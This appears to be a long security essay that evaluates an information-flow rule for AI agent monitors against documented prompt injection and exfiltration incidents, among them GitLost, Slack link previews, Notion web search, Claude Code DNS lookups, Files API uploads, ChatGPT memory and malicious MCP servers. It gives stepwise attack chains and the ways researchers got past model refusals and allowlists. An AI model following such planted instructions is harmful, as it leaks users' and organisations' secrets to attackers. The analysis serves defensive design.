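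1. The attacker opens an issue in an organisation's public repository. It reads like a note from a sales manager after a meeting and asks, among other things, for the contents of two READMEs, one in the public repository and one in a private repository.
2. Someone assigns the issue to a member of staff, which starts the workflow.
3. The agent reads the issue and fetches both READMEs through GitHub's tool server.
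4. The agent drafts a reply with the contents of both, and a separate job posts it as a public comment.

Noma's researchers assigned the issue themselves, but a real attacker would have to wait for the organisation to assign it. The private README contained only a couple of lines.

Four months earlier, GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had warned that an agent under an attacker's influence could leak secrets this way, by hiding them in issues, pull requests and comments. The product's safeguards included a firewall, read-only access to repositories and a check on everything the agent proposed to publish. The firewall didn't stop the leak because GitHub itself posted the comment, and read-only access didn't help because the attacker only needed the agent to read the private repository.

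The data leaked only when Noma began the last question with the word "Additionally", which got past the remaining safeguards. mcp.directory explains this as a failure of the check on outgoing text, while InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes it as a change in the model's behaviour.

Some developers denied that this was a flaw in GitHub. By default, the agent can read only its own repository and public ones, but Noma had added an access token that also covered private ones. GitHub's documentation advises against such broad tokens. mcp.directory replies that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it demonstrates, and that more organisations probably have such a token than have checked for one. Both points are fair, but neither changes what the agent did, so the dispute doesn't affect the test of the rule.

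The narrow version would have stopped GitLost at event 4, with the same labels as in the GitHub case. Unlike in that case, the comment tool needs no argument for the destination, because the agent's comment goes by default to the repository where the workflow runs. The monitor has to take the destination from the workflow's settings instead. It has plenty of time, because the job that posts comments starts only after the agent has finished.

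Invariant's rule would probably have worked too, partly by luck. The agent fetched both the public and the private README, and the second call would have broken the rule. If the attacker had not asked about the public README, and the product had put the issue's text into the context without a tool call, the agent would have opened only the private repository with a tool. The rule might then have missed the leak, if it didn't count the comment as a repository action.

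#### How close GitHub already was

GitHub had built most of a monitor for the order rule before GitLost. *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*, from GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, explains the model behind it. Every item has a set of secrecy tags, I, and the agent has its own set, A. The agent may read an item only if the agent has all of the item's tags (I ⊆ A), and may write to it only if the item has all of the agent's tags (A ⊆ I).

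In GitLost, the private README would have a tag for its repository, and a public comment would have none. The agent needs that tag to read the README but must have no tags to write the comment, so it can't do both.

If the agent's tags are fixed before the run, this is stricter than the order rule, because an agent with access to private code could never post in public, even before reading any of it. If the agent gets a tag whenever it reads something private, the result is "no send after reading a secret" with one tag per repository.

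But GitHub wasn't enforcing this part. GitHub Next states that the product labelled and tracked private data but did not yet prevent leaks to unauthorised destinations. GitHub also documents that a workflow may read every repository its token covers unless the developer sets a limit. GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026), the documentation for the gateway between agent and tool servers, shows that without a limit the output guard accepts everything, as it did in Noma's demonstration.

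The simplest remedy is a one-line setting that limits the workflow to the repository it runs in. This is a fixed form of Invariant's rule, and it would have prevented GitLost whatever the order of events.

At first there was no fix in code, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Six days after the disclosure, GitHub merged a change to the product (*feat*, 2026) that lets developers opt out of default protections against private-to-public data flows. One appears to restrict the agent to public repositories. The other appears to check whether an output will be publicly visible, which is the label the order rule needs for a send. In strict mode, developers can't switch off both protections at once.

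#### Have newer models solved the problem?

GitLost shows that the pattern was still present in products in the summer of 2026, but Noma's workflow used Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Willison (2026) cites a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In 72 prompt injection scenarios, none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in the auto mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Willison, who had predicted a disaster with coding agents in 2026, would love to believe that the problem is solved but remains cautious.

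The result is impressive and suggests that the attacks of 2025 are out of date for users of those models, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. Even if the 72 scenarios were a random sample of all possible ones, a clean record would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4 per cent of scenarios. Attackers also don't choose at random. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* reports that Noma's researchers tried variations until one worked. An attacker with a free GitHub account can do the same.

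## What if the send does not look like a send?

The calculator in Invariant Labs' demonstration sent data out, and no list of sending tools would have included it. A stranger had built it to do this, but in four other leaks from 2025, the data left through an ordinary tool from a reputable company: a post to a private channel, a web search, a network test and an upload to the vendor's own service. The narrow version of the rule could have stopped all four, but only if it counted each of these actions as a send, and most developers would start with a narrower definition.

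### A post to a private Slack channel

When Anthropic introduced MCP, it published a tool server for Slack as one of its examples. A developer can limit this server to a single private channel, and may then feel safe letting the agent post without approval. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* shows how data gets out anyway:

1. The developer asks Claude Code to analyse a source file, which contains instructions in invisible characters.
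2. The agent reads the project's settings file, which contains an API key.
3. The agent posts a message to Slack with a link to the attacker's server. The link's address contains the key.
4. Slack requests the address to make a preview of the page, and the attacker's server records the key.

Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* had already warned in 2024 that Slack previews links by default in all messages from users and apps. If the link leads to an image, several Slack programs request the image, so the key in the link leaks more than once.

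Rehberger reported the flaw on 27 May 2025. Two days later, Anthropic archived the server, which ended its maintenance, though it's unclear whether the report was the reason. Anthropic therefore never released a patch, although people were downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week. The fix is two lines of code that stop Slack from making previews, and users had to add them themselves. Rehberger expected the flaw to get no CVE number, but GCVE's *CVE-2025-34072* (2025) gives it one, published on 2 July.

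A monitor that checks who can read the channel would allow event 3, because only colleagues can. The outsider receives the key at event 4, which happens on Slack's servers, much as a Teams service made the final request in EchoLeak. The monitor therefore has to block the post, and its rules have to account for Slack's previews, which don't appear in the tool call. If it treats every post as a send while previews are on, the leak counts as "stopped by the narrow version". Once the developer turns previews off, the monitor can safely go back to checking the channel's members.

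Link previews cause a similar problem for people who talk to an agent through a messaging app. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported in February 2026 that OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant, was exposed by default on Telegram. The link can be in the agent's reply to its own user, so only the wide version of the rule would stop the leak. A preview makes the request without a click, whereas the user had to click such a link in the Slack AI leak of 2024. OpenClaw has a setting to turn off Telegram previews.

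### A web search in Notion

Notion is a workspace for company documents, and its version 3.0 introduced agents in September 2025. Within a day or so, Abi Raghuram of the security firm CodeIntegrity had found a leak, which Willison and The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describe:

1. The user uploads a PDF that looks like a customer feedback report and asks for a summary. The PDF also contains instructions in white text on a white background.
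2. The agent reads the company's client list.
3. The agent joins the clients' names and revenue figures into one string and adds it to a web address on the attacker's server.
4. The agent enters this address as a query in its web search tool. The tool contacts the attacker's server, which records the data.

The leak was possible because the search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Willison suggested removing the tool's ability to accept addresses. On 22 September, Notion instead announced better detection of hidden instructions, a setting that lets administrators turn off web access, and a requirement that users approve suspicious or model-written links before an agent opens them. Notion now lets customers restrict which addresses an agent can open.

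The leak counts as "stopped by the narrow version" if the client list was labeled secret, the agent opened it with a tool call, and the rule treats a web search as a send. If Notion had loaded the list into the context automatically, only the wide version would have stopped the leak.

Searching the web looks like reading, so a developer could easily leave it off a list of sends. If it is on the list, the agent can still search until it reads a secret. *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025) tested an attack in which an agent's first web search brings in planted instructions. The agent then looks up confidential data in the company's knowledge base and sends it out with a second web search. The rule would allow the first search, since the agent has read nothing secret yet, and block the second.

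The drawback is that the user can't search the web after the agent has opened a secret document. Willison's change would make the tool accept only search terms, so a query would go to the search company instead of a server the attacker had chosen. An employer who trusted that company could then leave search available.

### A name lookup in Claude Code

Before a computer can contact a server by name, it must look up the server's numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). The owner of a domain can run the machine that answers lookups for every name under that domain. If an agent looks up a name that consists of a password followed by an attacker's domain, the attacker receives the password, even if the computer never connects to the address afterwards.

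Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* used this against Anthropic's coding agent:

1. The developer asks Claude Code to review a file that contains instructions.
2. The agent searches the project's settings file for an API key.
3. The agent runs ping, a command that tests whether another machine is reachable, on a name that begins with the key.
4. The developer's computer looks up the name, and the attacker's server records it.

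Claude Code normally asked before it ran a shell command, but Anthropic had exempted some commands. Rehberger found the list of exemptions in the program's code and asked Claude which of them an attacker could abuse. Claude picked out ping and three commands for looking up domain names. It refused Rehberger's first, direct requests to leak the key, so he disguised the search for it in his final instructions. Claude also refused to contact domains well known from security testing, but it did contact Rehberger's own domain.

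Rehberger reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and proposed requiring approval for all four commands. Anthropic fixed it by 6 June, in version 1.0.4. GCVE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) attributes the flaw to an "overly broad allowlist of safe commands". Anthropic had in effect written a list of commands that were not sends, but at least four of them could send data.

The narrow version of the rule would have stopped this leak if the monitor counted ping as a send and the agent searched the settings file in an earlier command.

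### An upload to Anthropic's own service

Claude can write programs and run them in a sandbox, an isolated machine that limits what they can reach. In 2025, Anthropic let these programs use the network, but by default they could contact only a short list of domains, mainly for downloading software packages. The first entry was Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' programs use Claude.

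In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger turned that entry into a way out:

1. The user asks Claude to summarise a document that contains instructions.
2. Claude looks up the user's most recent chat and saves it to a file in the sandbox.
3. Claude runs a short program that uploads the file to Anthropic's Files API with the attacker's API key.
4. The file appears in the attacker's Anthropic account.

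Anthropic uses the API key to identify which customer is making a request, so the upload, made with the attacker's key, went to the attacker's account instead of the user's. One upload could carry up to 30 megabytes, far more than an image address or a name lookup. The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then kept refusing, apparently because a key in plain view looked suspicious. Encoding the key didn't reliably prevent these refusals, but surrounding it with harmless code did.

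Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report an hour later as a model safety issue outside its reporting programme's scope. On 30 October, Anthropic said this was a mistake and such reports were in scope. The route was still open in January 2026, when PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* used it against Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, two days after Cowork's release. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* later described the fix for Cowork. A proxy inside the agent's virtual machine now passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry that session's own token, so it rejects requests that use the attacker's key.

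A monitor that checked only who owns the destination would allow the upload, because a user of Claude already trusts Anthropic with the chats. But the user doesn't trust Anthropic's other customers with them, so the monitor has to define a destination as a service together with an account. With that definition, and with past chats labelled secret, the narrow version of the rule would stop the leak at event 3. This version would be hard to apply by reading the program Claude is about to run, because an attacker can disguise a key in code. Refusing any program with network access after Claude reads a secret is cruder but more reliable.

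### When one command both reads and sends

In PromptArmor's attack on Cowork, the user connects a folder of property documents and uploads a file with hidden instructions. The agent then runs one shell command that takes a confidential loan estimate from the folder and uploads it. That command is a read-and-send event, like the tool that mails a file in one call. If the agent has not read a secret before this command, only the backward formula, G(send → ¬O read), forbids it.

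In the Claude Code leak, the instructions told the agent to replace part of the ping command with the result of a search. Every form of the rule would block the ping if the agent ran the search first as a separate command, but only the backward formula would block it if the agent nested the search inside the ping command.

The backward formula helps only if the monitor recognises both the read and the send, and it can't reliably do so from the text of a command. Rehberger's disguised search, for example, didn't spell out the name of the settings file. A cautious monitor could treat every shell command as reading everything it can open and sending data everywhere it can connect. On a machine with secrets and a network connection, the formula would then forbid every shell command from the start of the session, including one that only lists the files in a folder.

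To get a usable shell, the developer has to keep secrets off the machine, cut off the network, or use a monitor inside the operating system. Claude Code's newer sandbox cuts off the network by default and still allows reads. A monitor inside the operating system records the read and the send separately, as long as it counts name lookups as network requests.

### Why checking the answer misses the leak

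Vendors also look for leaks in the text the model writes for the user. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a check would miss. The agent it tested used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and had a web request tool. Its context contained a secret API key from the start.

The user always asked for a summary of a web page. The software automatically previewed the link by adding the page's title, description and text to the context. This material included an instruction to send the key to another server, disguised in one example as a connectivity check. Unlike Slack's previews, which sent data out, this preview added the attacker's text to the context.

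The experiment varied where the instruction was on the page, whether the link led there directly or through redirects, and whether the agent was told to send the key whole or in four pieces. It ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88 per cent. The rate was 99 per cent when the agent was told to send the whole key and 77 per cent when it was told to send pieces. In 120 runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server.

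In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user was a harmless summary. The key was in the arguments of a tool call, so checking the answer would not have revealed the leak. Splitting the key also makes it harder to find in the requests, since each one contains only four characters and a filter that looks for a complete key would miss them. The figures on how much of the key leaked this way are less trustworthy, because Lan and colleagues report fewer leaks within the first three requests than within the first one, which is impossible under their own definition.

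The order rule would refuse the first request whether it carried the whole key or only part of it. But the key was in the context without a tool call, so this leak is classed as "stopped only by the wide version". Because the key was there before the user typed anything, the rule would also block every other web request to an outside server, just as it would block images in a chat where everything counts as secret.

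The leak rate of 88 per cent is weak evidence about current products, because the model was small, its standing instructions were minimal, and the secret was in plain view. Lan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may follow planted instructions more reliably, but they did not test any, and Trajectory Labs' results with recent Claude models suggest the opposite. Lan and colleagues' finding about harmless answers applies more widely, because any agent can finish its task normally after a leak.

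Lan and colleagues also compared defences, running each 30 times in a setting where the undefended agent always leaked. Adding a warning to the developer's instructions reduced the leak rate to 67 per cent. Marking the web page as untrusted data made no difference on its own, but combining it with the warning lowered the rate to 57 per cent. A list of permitted domains stopped every leak, although the agent attempted one in every run. This result was nearly certain because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list, but it does show that a defence can work even after the model has been fooled.

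Runs with a filter for random-looking strings also had no leaks, but the agent didn't attempt any. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided such strings because of the monitoring. That seems unlikely, because their description of the filter includes nothing that would have made the model aware of it.

### Can the list of sends be completed?

Adding each of these tools to the list of sends after a leak would still leave the list incomplete, because whether a tool call sends data out depends partly on what other programs do with it. A Slack post is a send only while Slack makes link previews, and a Notion search was a send only because the tool opened web addresses. Editing a private page can also send data out. PromptArmor leaked salary expectations and candidate feedback by having Notion's assistant insert an image into a hiring document. A software update can change any of this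 without changing the tool's name.

The alternative is to deny all network access except to named destinations. Omitting a destination from that list blocks some legitimate work, which the user will notice and can report, whereas a tool missing from the list of sends lets data out.

The order rule can use a list of destinations too:

G(out(d) ∧ ¬permitted(d) → ¬O read)

Here out(d) is true of any event that could cause a request to destination d. The agent can use the whole web until it reads a secret, and only permitted destinations after that. If the monitor can't determine where a command might connect, it treats the destination as not permitted.

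The table compares the two lists on the four leaks. The middle column shows the results if the developer wrote the list of sends without knowing about these attacks.

| Leak | A list of sends by tool name | A list of permitted destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Slack tool server | Misses it if posts to a private channel count as internal | Misses it, because the agent contacts only Slack |
| Notion search | Misses it, because searching looks like reading | Stops it if the search tool has to follow the list |
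| Claude Code name lookup | Misses it, because ping looks like a harmless test | Stops it if the list also applies to name lookups |
| Files API upload | Misses it, because the tool only runs code | Misses it, because Anthropic's API is on the list |

Denying by default is clearly better, but the conditions in the right-hand column are easy to overlook. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes how data could leave the isolated machine on which ChatGPT runs code. OpenAI had guardrails against direct outbound requests, but domain name lookups could still carry data to the public internet. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026, and there is no evidence that attackers had used it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

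The choice of which addresses to allow matters as much as which requests are checked. By default, the browser tool in Google's Antigravity editor could visit only listed domains, but one of them was a site where anyone can set up a page that records incoming requests. Willison describes an attack from November 2025 that used that site to collect cloud credentials. Anthropic was stricter with the tool Claude uses to open web pages. It accepted only exact addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. Allowing links of the third kind made the letter-by-letter leak of 2026 possible, and Anthropic has since stopped allowing them.

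OpenAI now offers restricted network access as an option called Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits outbound requests that could carry data to an attacker but doesn't try to keep planted instructions out. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, says that it removes some functionality and is meant for people at higher risk. Willison welcomes it but infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection. An order rule could preserve more functionality by turning on the restrictions only after ChatGPT had read something secret.

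The Files API leak is harder to prevent with a list of allowed destinations. The data left through Anthropic's API, which had to stay on the list because Cowork can't function without it. Anthropic concluded that allowing a domain is better understood as a "capability grant", because it allows everything the agent can do through that domain, including uploads to a stranger's account. In the formula, d therefore has to specify the operation and the account as well as the server.

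Somebody then has to check the account on every request. Anthropic put its proxy inside Cowork's virtual machine because its servers can't tell a request from Cowork apart from any other customer's. An employer could run a similar proxy for a service whose traffic it can inspect and whose account keys it knows. This wouldn't work for Slack's previews, because those requests start on Slack's servers. The employer would have to turn previews off or treat every post as a send.

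## Which leaks leave no read followed by a send in the agent's trace?

In the Slack, Notion and Claude Code leaks, a monitor could have found a read followed by a send in one run if it knew which actions to count as reads and sends. Other leaks never produce that sequence. The attack may begin in one chat and take effect in another, the secret may reach the model without a read, or another program may do the sending, as in two real thefts from 2025.

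### Instructions that outlast the chat

In 2023, OpenAI added custom instructions to ChatGPT, which let a user save text once and have it added to every exchange. In Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*, the saved text makes ChatGPT end each answer with an image whose address contains a summary of the user's message and the answer. Every turn of every chat then leaked, because OpenAI had not yet fixed the image flaw. Rehberger compares this to an email forwarding rule that an intruder sets up once to keep receiving the victim's mail. The demonstration starts with the text already saved, so an attacker would first have needed access to the account or a way to persuade the user to paste it in.

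ChatGPT's memory feature removed that obstacle in 2024. The model can save notes about the user with a tool called bio, and ChatGPT adds them to the context of every new chat. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* found that a Google document or an uploaded image could get the model to save notes chosen by an attacker. Web pages worked less reliably. ChatGPT at first refused to save anything after browsing, but sometimes did so if the page also included a request for a picture. OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue, not a security flaw.

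Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* describes a complete leak that Rehberger reported to OpenAI in June 2024. The table applies the wide version of the rule to this leak, using a monitor that labels the user's private messages as secret and resets with each new chat.

| Chat | Event | What the monitor does | State after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | ChatGPT opens a web page with planted instructions | Allows it | no secret read |
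| First | ChatGPT saves a memory containing the instructions | Allows it, because the memory stays in the user's account | no secret read |
| Second | The product loads the memory into the context | Allows it, because the memory contains no secret | no secret read |
| Second | The user types something private | Changes state | secret read |
| Second | ChatGPT ends its answer with an image that has the message in its address | Allows it, because only the user receives the answer | secret read |
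| Second | The ChatGPT app requests the image from the attacker's server | Refuses it | secret read |

Resetting the state does no harm here, because only an instruction passes from the first chat to the second. Each later chat has its own secret and its own image request. Both demonstrations therefore count as "stopped only by the wide version", and they have the same labelling problem as other image leaks.

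The memory leak worked in ChatGPT's macOS app, which had the same gap in OpenAI's check on image addresses as the iPhone app. OpenAI closed the image route in September 2024, in version 1.2024.247 of the app. Outside documents could still cause ChatGPT to save memories, so a planted instruction could stay in memory and later leak data by another route. The order rule has the same limitation, since it blocks the send but leaves the instruction in place. ChatGPT displays "Memory updated" when it saves a memory, and users can delete a planted one if they notice it.

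#### Agents that wake up on a timer

*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests planted instructions on Nanobot, an open-source personal assistant with a memory file and a list of scheduled tasks. A timer wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to carry out the tasks. In one example, an email gets the agent to add a task to its list that sends the user's newest private documents to the attacker each time the agent wakes.

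In 30 attacks on the task list, the share that planted an entry ranged from 3 per cent with GPT-5.4 to 93 per cent with Qwen3-235B. Planted entries kept working over five later sessions with little sign of decay. This is less surprising given that the agent received the same files and prompt each time, whereas a real user's files would change. GPT-5.4's result also rests on a single planted entry. More worryingly, agents with explicit permission to inspect and edit both files never removed or corrected anything.

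The order rule works well against these scheduled leaks because the agent starts with an empty conversation and has to read the documents and send them in the same session. If the documents have secret labels and the agent opens them with a tool, the narrow version of the rule stops the leak. The monitor doesn't have to tell a planted task from one the user wanted. Xu and colleagues argue that this is very hard to do from the task's text when the agent reads it back.

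### When the secret moves to a later session

Resetting the state is dangerous if the secret is in the saved notes. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Mem0, a memory store. An agent saves a confidential revenue forecast. Three days later, the user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the forecast and copies it into the report. If the report went to an outsider, the original read and the send would be in different sessions, and a monitor that keeps its labels only while it runs would have lost them before the send.

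To fix this, the monitor can mark any note saved after a secret read as secret, so that loading it in a later session counts as a read. The narrow version would then stop a leak to an outsider in the Mem0 example, because the agent retrieves the note with a tool. Cai and colleagues' program NeuroTaint stores labels this way, but it can't refuse a send because it examines logs after a run.

If the label is kept, the number of chats barred from sending depends on how the product loads its memory. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) distinguishes stored information that enters the context by default from information that enters only under certain conditions, such as a search. ChatGPT's saved memories entered by default in Rehberger's tests, so one secret memory would mark every later chat "secret read" before the user typed anything, and sends would be banned until someone deleted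 the memory. If the product retrieved memories only when needed, the ban would affect only the chats that used the secret one.

### A tool that collects the conversation

A secret can also reach the model without a read when the user types it. In April 2025, Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* described a malicious tool server that exploits this with a tool posing as a spellchecker that also verifies compliance.

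1. The user connects the server, and the tool's description enters the context.
2. The user chats as usual, perhaps sharing a password or an unannounced business plan.
3. The user types a phrase that the description sets as a trigger, such as "thank you".
4. The model calls the tool with the whole conversation as an argument, and the attacker receives it.

The attack gets around MCP's principle that the full conversation stays with the host, because the model copies the conversation into the tool call. The trigger also keeps the tool inactive until the conversation contains something worth stealing. Trail of Bits suggests that an attacker could use the format of a bank account number or a cloud access key as the trigger. The theft can continue for weeks if the user leaves the server connected.

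If the user typed the secret, the trace has a send but no read, so the leak counts as "stopped only by the wide version". That version would have to treat the user's messages as secret, as in the image leaks. The narrow version would block event 4 only if the agent had already opened a labelled file and the monitor treated calls to a stranger's server as sends, as it must for Invariant Labs' calculator.

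Trail of Bits recommends reviewing tool descriptions before connecting a server, alerting the user when a description changes, disconnecting unused servers and not approving calls automatically. Reviewing the description seems the most useful here, since a spellchecker has no good reason to require every earlier message. An alert about changes would miss this tool, as it would have missed the calculator.

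### The blind copy in postmark-mcp

In September 2025, a tool server stole emails while the agent did exactly what its user had asked. The server was named postmark-mcp, after Postmark, a service that sends email for other companies' software. A developer with no connection to Postmark had published it on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Postmark says it had not published a tool server there itself.

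The security firm Koi discovered the theft. It found that the developer had copied Postmark's code and that the package worked properly until version 1.0.16. That version added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September.

A few hundred users is plausible, but the number of stolen emails is a guess. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and assumed a fifth were in active use, which gives 300 organisations. It then assumed each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, which gives 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails daily. Paubox puts all downloads before the package's removal at 1,643, barely more than one week at Koi's rate. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, only two days before the malicious version. If both figures are right, the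 package had little time to become the established tool that Koi describes.

The attack needed no prompt injection. The agent's trace contains an ordinary call to an email tool, with the recipient the user wanted. An extra recipient appears only in the email the server then sends to Postmark.

The narrow version of the rule would have allowed this call if the agent had read no secret, for example because the user had dictated the email, or if the intended recipient was entitled to the information. The wide version covers the blind copy in principle, because the agent's call caused it. But the copy left in the same request as the legitimate email, so the monitor would have had to inspect the server's own traffic and check every recipient. If the monitor could do this and the email's contents were labeled secret, the leak counts as "stopped only by the wide version". Otherwise, it counts as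 "not stopped", which is the more realistic verdict.

A company that could inspect this traffic would have a better check than the order rule. It could compare the recipients in the tool call with those in the outgoing email and block the email if they differed, regardless of what the agent had read.

Invariant Labs' check for changed tool descriptions would not have caught the leak, because only the server's code changed. Reviewing the package's code and pinning that version would have kept the malicious line out, at least until the next upgrade. Asking Postmark whether the package was official would have kept it out altogether. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi got in touch, but installed copies kept working. Koi and Postmark told users to remove them, search their email logs and replace any passwords they had sent by email.

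### The Nx malware that put agents to work

Nx is a tool for building software projects, with millions of downloads a week. On 26 August 2025, an attacker used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions on npm. They stayed there for about four hours, according to Nx's own account by Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, analyses the script that ran when someone installed one of them:

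1. The script looks for three command-line agents, Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q.
2. It starts each one it finds, with settings that skip permission prompts. It asks the agent to search the disk for potentially sensitive files and list their locations in a local file.
3. The script itself collects the developer's GitHub and npm access tokens.
4. The script reads the files on the agent's list.
5. The script uploads everything to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account.

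The agent's work ends at event 2. Its trace shows a search for files and a write to the local disk, but no send. The agent didn't need to read a secret either, because the script needed only the files' locations. Some versions of the request included an instruction not to open the files. The request reached the agent as if the user had typed it, so this was not prompt injection.

The leak counts as "not stopped" under either version. A stricter rule for the agent would probably have failed too. The malware ran with the developer's access rights and could turn off the agent's permission prompts, so it might also have been able to start the agent without a monitor. That breaks Fredrikson's condition that the monitor must be safe from tampering.

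The damage was large, but the agents contributed little to it. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, and that over 2,000 of those secrets were verified. About half of the victims had at least one of the three agents installed, but the agents' searches led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. The roughly 20,000 stolen files contained fewer than 100 working secrets.

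Most of the harm came from tokens that the script took directly. GitHub disabled the public repositories after about eight hours, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), but by then others could have copied the tokens. In a second phase, an attacker used leaked tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories across at least 480 accounts public.

The rule would have been more useful if a monitor had applied it to the install script instead of the agent. The script is the kind of outside code Schneider had in mind. A monitor in the operating system could have blocked the upload after the script read a secret file or token. It would also have had to track the helper programs the script started, such as the one that supplied the GitHub token. Kurmi's company, StepSecurity, ran a malicious version under its own monitor, which flagged the requests to GitHub as unusual for an installation.

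An agent can also start such an installation. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), which reproduces the Nx team's advisory, lists AI agents among the less obvious ways that a package gets installed. The agent's trace would then contain a single install command and would not show the reads and the upload that happen within it. If this were the agent's first command, only the backward formula could forbid it, and only if the monitor counted every installation as both a read and a send.

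A simpler control is to wait before installing new versions. StepSecurity offers a check that, by default, rejects package versions less than two days old. It would have blocked the malicious Nx releases, because npm removed them within hours. Nx has stopped using long-lived publishing tokens and now requires a person to approve each release. The malicious versions lacked the signed record of origin that Nx's normal releases carry, but npm still let people install them.

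### Access granted before the secret exists

An agent can also open the way out before there is anything to leak. In another invented example, Dana's assistant has tools for email and shared folders:

1. Planted text in an email gets the assistant to share an empty project folder with an outside address.
2. A week later, in the same long session, Dana asks for a summary of the salary file, to go in that folder. The assistant reads the file.
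3. The assistant saves the summary in the folder.
4. The outsider opens the folder and reads it.

If the monitor counts only the sharing as a send, the send comes before the read. Both formulas allow this order, and so does Schneider's automaton. But the outsider gets nothing from an empty folder. The salary figures become available to them at event 3, so saving the summary also meets the definition of a send. The monitor needs a rule that takes account of who can already open the folder:

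G(save(f) ∧ shared_outside(f) → ¬O read)

Here f stands for any folder. The tool call specifies the folder but not who can open it, so the monitor has to look up the current permissions, as it does to check whether a GitHub repository is public. The leak counts as "stopped by the narrow version" if the monitor does this lookup, and otherwise as "not stopped".

If Dana moves the salary file into the folder by hand, the agent neither reads nor saves anything, and the leak counts as "not stopped" under either version. An email forwarding rule causes the same problem. The agent sets it up with one call, perhaps before any secret has arrived, and the mail provider then forwards each new message without the agent.

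A better control for these cases is to require Dana's approval before the agent gives an outsider lasting access, whatever the agent has read so far. An expiry date on the access would limit the damage if Dana approved it by mistake.

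## Would a rule that also watches for untrusted content have done better?

"No send after reading a secret" blocks Dana's email to a supplier even if the assistant has read nothing an attacker could have written. A monitor could also record whether untrusted content has entered the context, and refuse a send only if the agent has read both a secret and untrusted content. This would let more harmless work go ahead, but it can't stop any leak that the original rule misses, because it only adds a condition for refusing. A rule against sending after reading any untrusted content, whether or not the agent has read a secret, does stop some of those leaks, but it blocks a lot of ordinary work.

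### The lethal trifecta as a rule about events

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three abilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Vendors had fixed almost all the leaks Willison lists, usually by blocking the way to send data out. Users who combine tools from different makers don't get this protection, so Willison advises them to avoid combining all three abilities.

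The trifecta concerns what an agent can do, and an email assistant has all three abilities from the moment Dana turns it on. In a given session it may use only one or two of them. A rule about events can wait until the assistant has used them:

G(send → ¬(O read ∧ O untrusted))

Here "untrusted" is true of an event that brings untrusted content into the context, and ∧ means "and". The monitor now needs four states: nothing read, a secret only, untrusted content only, and both. It blocks sends only in the last state.

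In Dana's leak, the outsider's email arrives at event 2 and the salary file at event 3, so the monitor still refuses event 4. If Dana instead opens the salary file first thing in the morning and dictates an email to the company's outside accountant, the original rule refuses that email, while the trifecta rule allows it because the assistant has read nothing from an outsider.

The monitor needs a second set of labels to watch for untrusted content. These are sometimes easier to get than labels for secrets, since a mail server can identify which senders are outside the company. They are harder to get for a file on a developer's disk, which could have come from anyone.

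### Why the two reads can come in either order

In Dana's case the planted text comes before the secret, so it is tempting to write that order into the rule:

G(send → ¬O(read ∧ O untrusted))

This version refuses a send only if the agent read a secret at the same time as the untrusted content or later. It would miss a leak like EchoLeak if the employee had used Copilot for something confidential earlier in the same chat:

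| Event | Untrusted content first | Either order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The employee asks about next year's budget, and the product retrieves a secret document | Allows it | Allows it |
| 2. The employee asks about parental leave, and the product retrieves the attacker's email | Allows it | Allows it |
| 3. The model writes an answer with budget figures in an image address | Allows it | Allows it |
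| 4. The browser requests the image | Allows it, because no secret arrived after the email | Refuses it |

Planted text can refer to anything already in the conversation, as it did in Ravia's attack. In the original EchoLeak, the email and the internal documents arrived together, so a log might list the documents first. A rule that instead required the secret to come first would miss Dana's leak.

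### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the trifecta into a limit for developers. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it changes state or communicates externally

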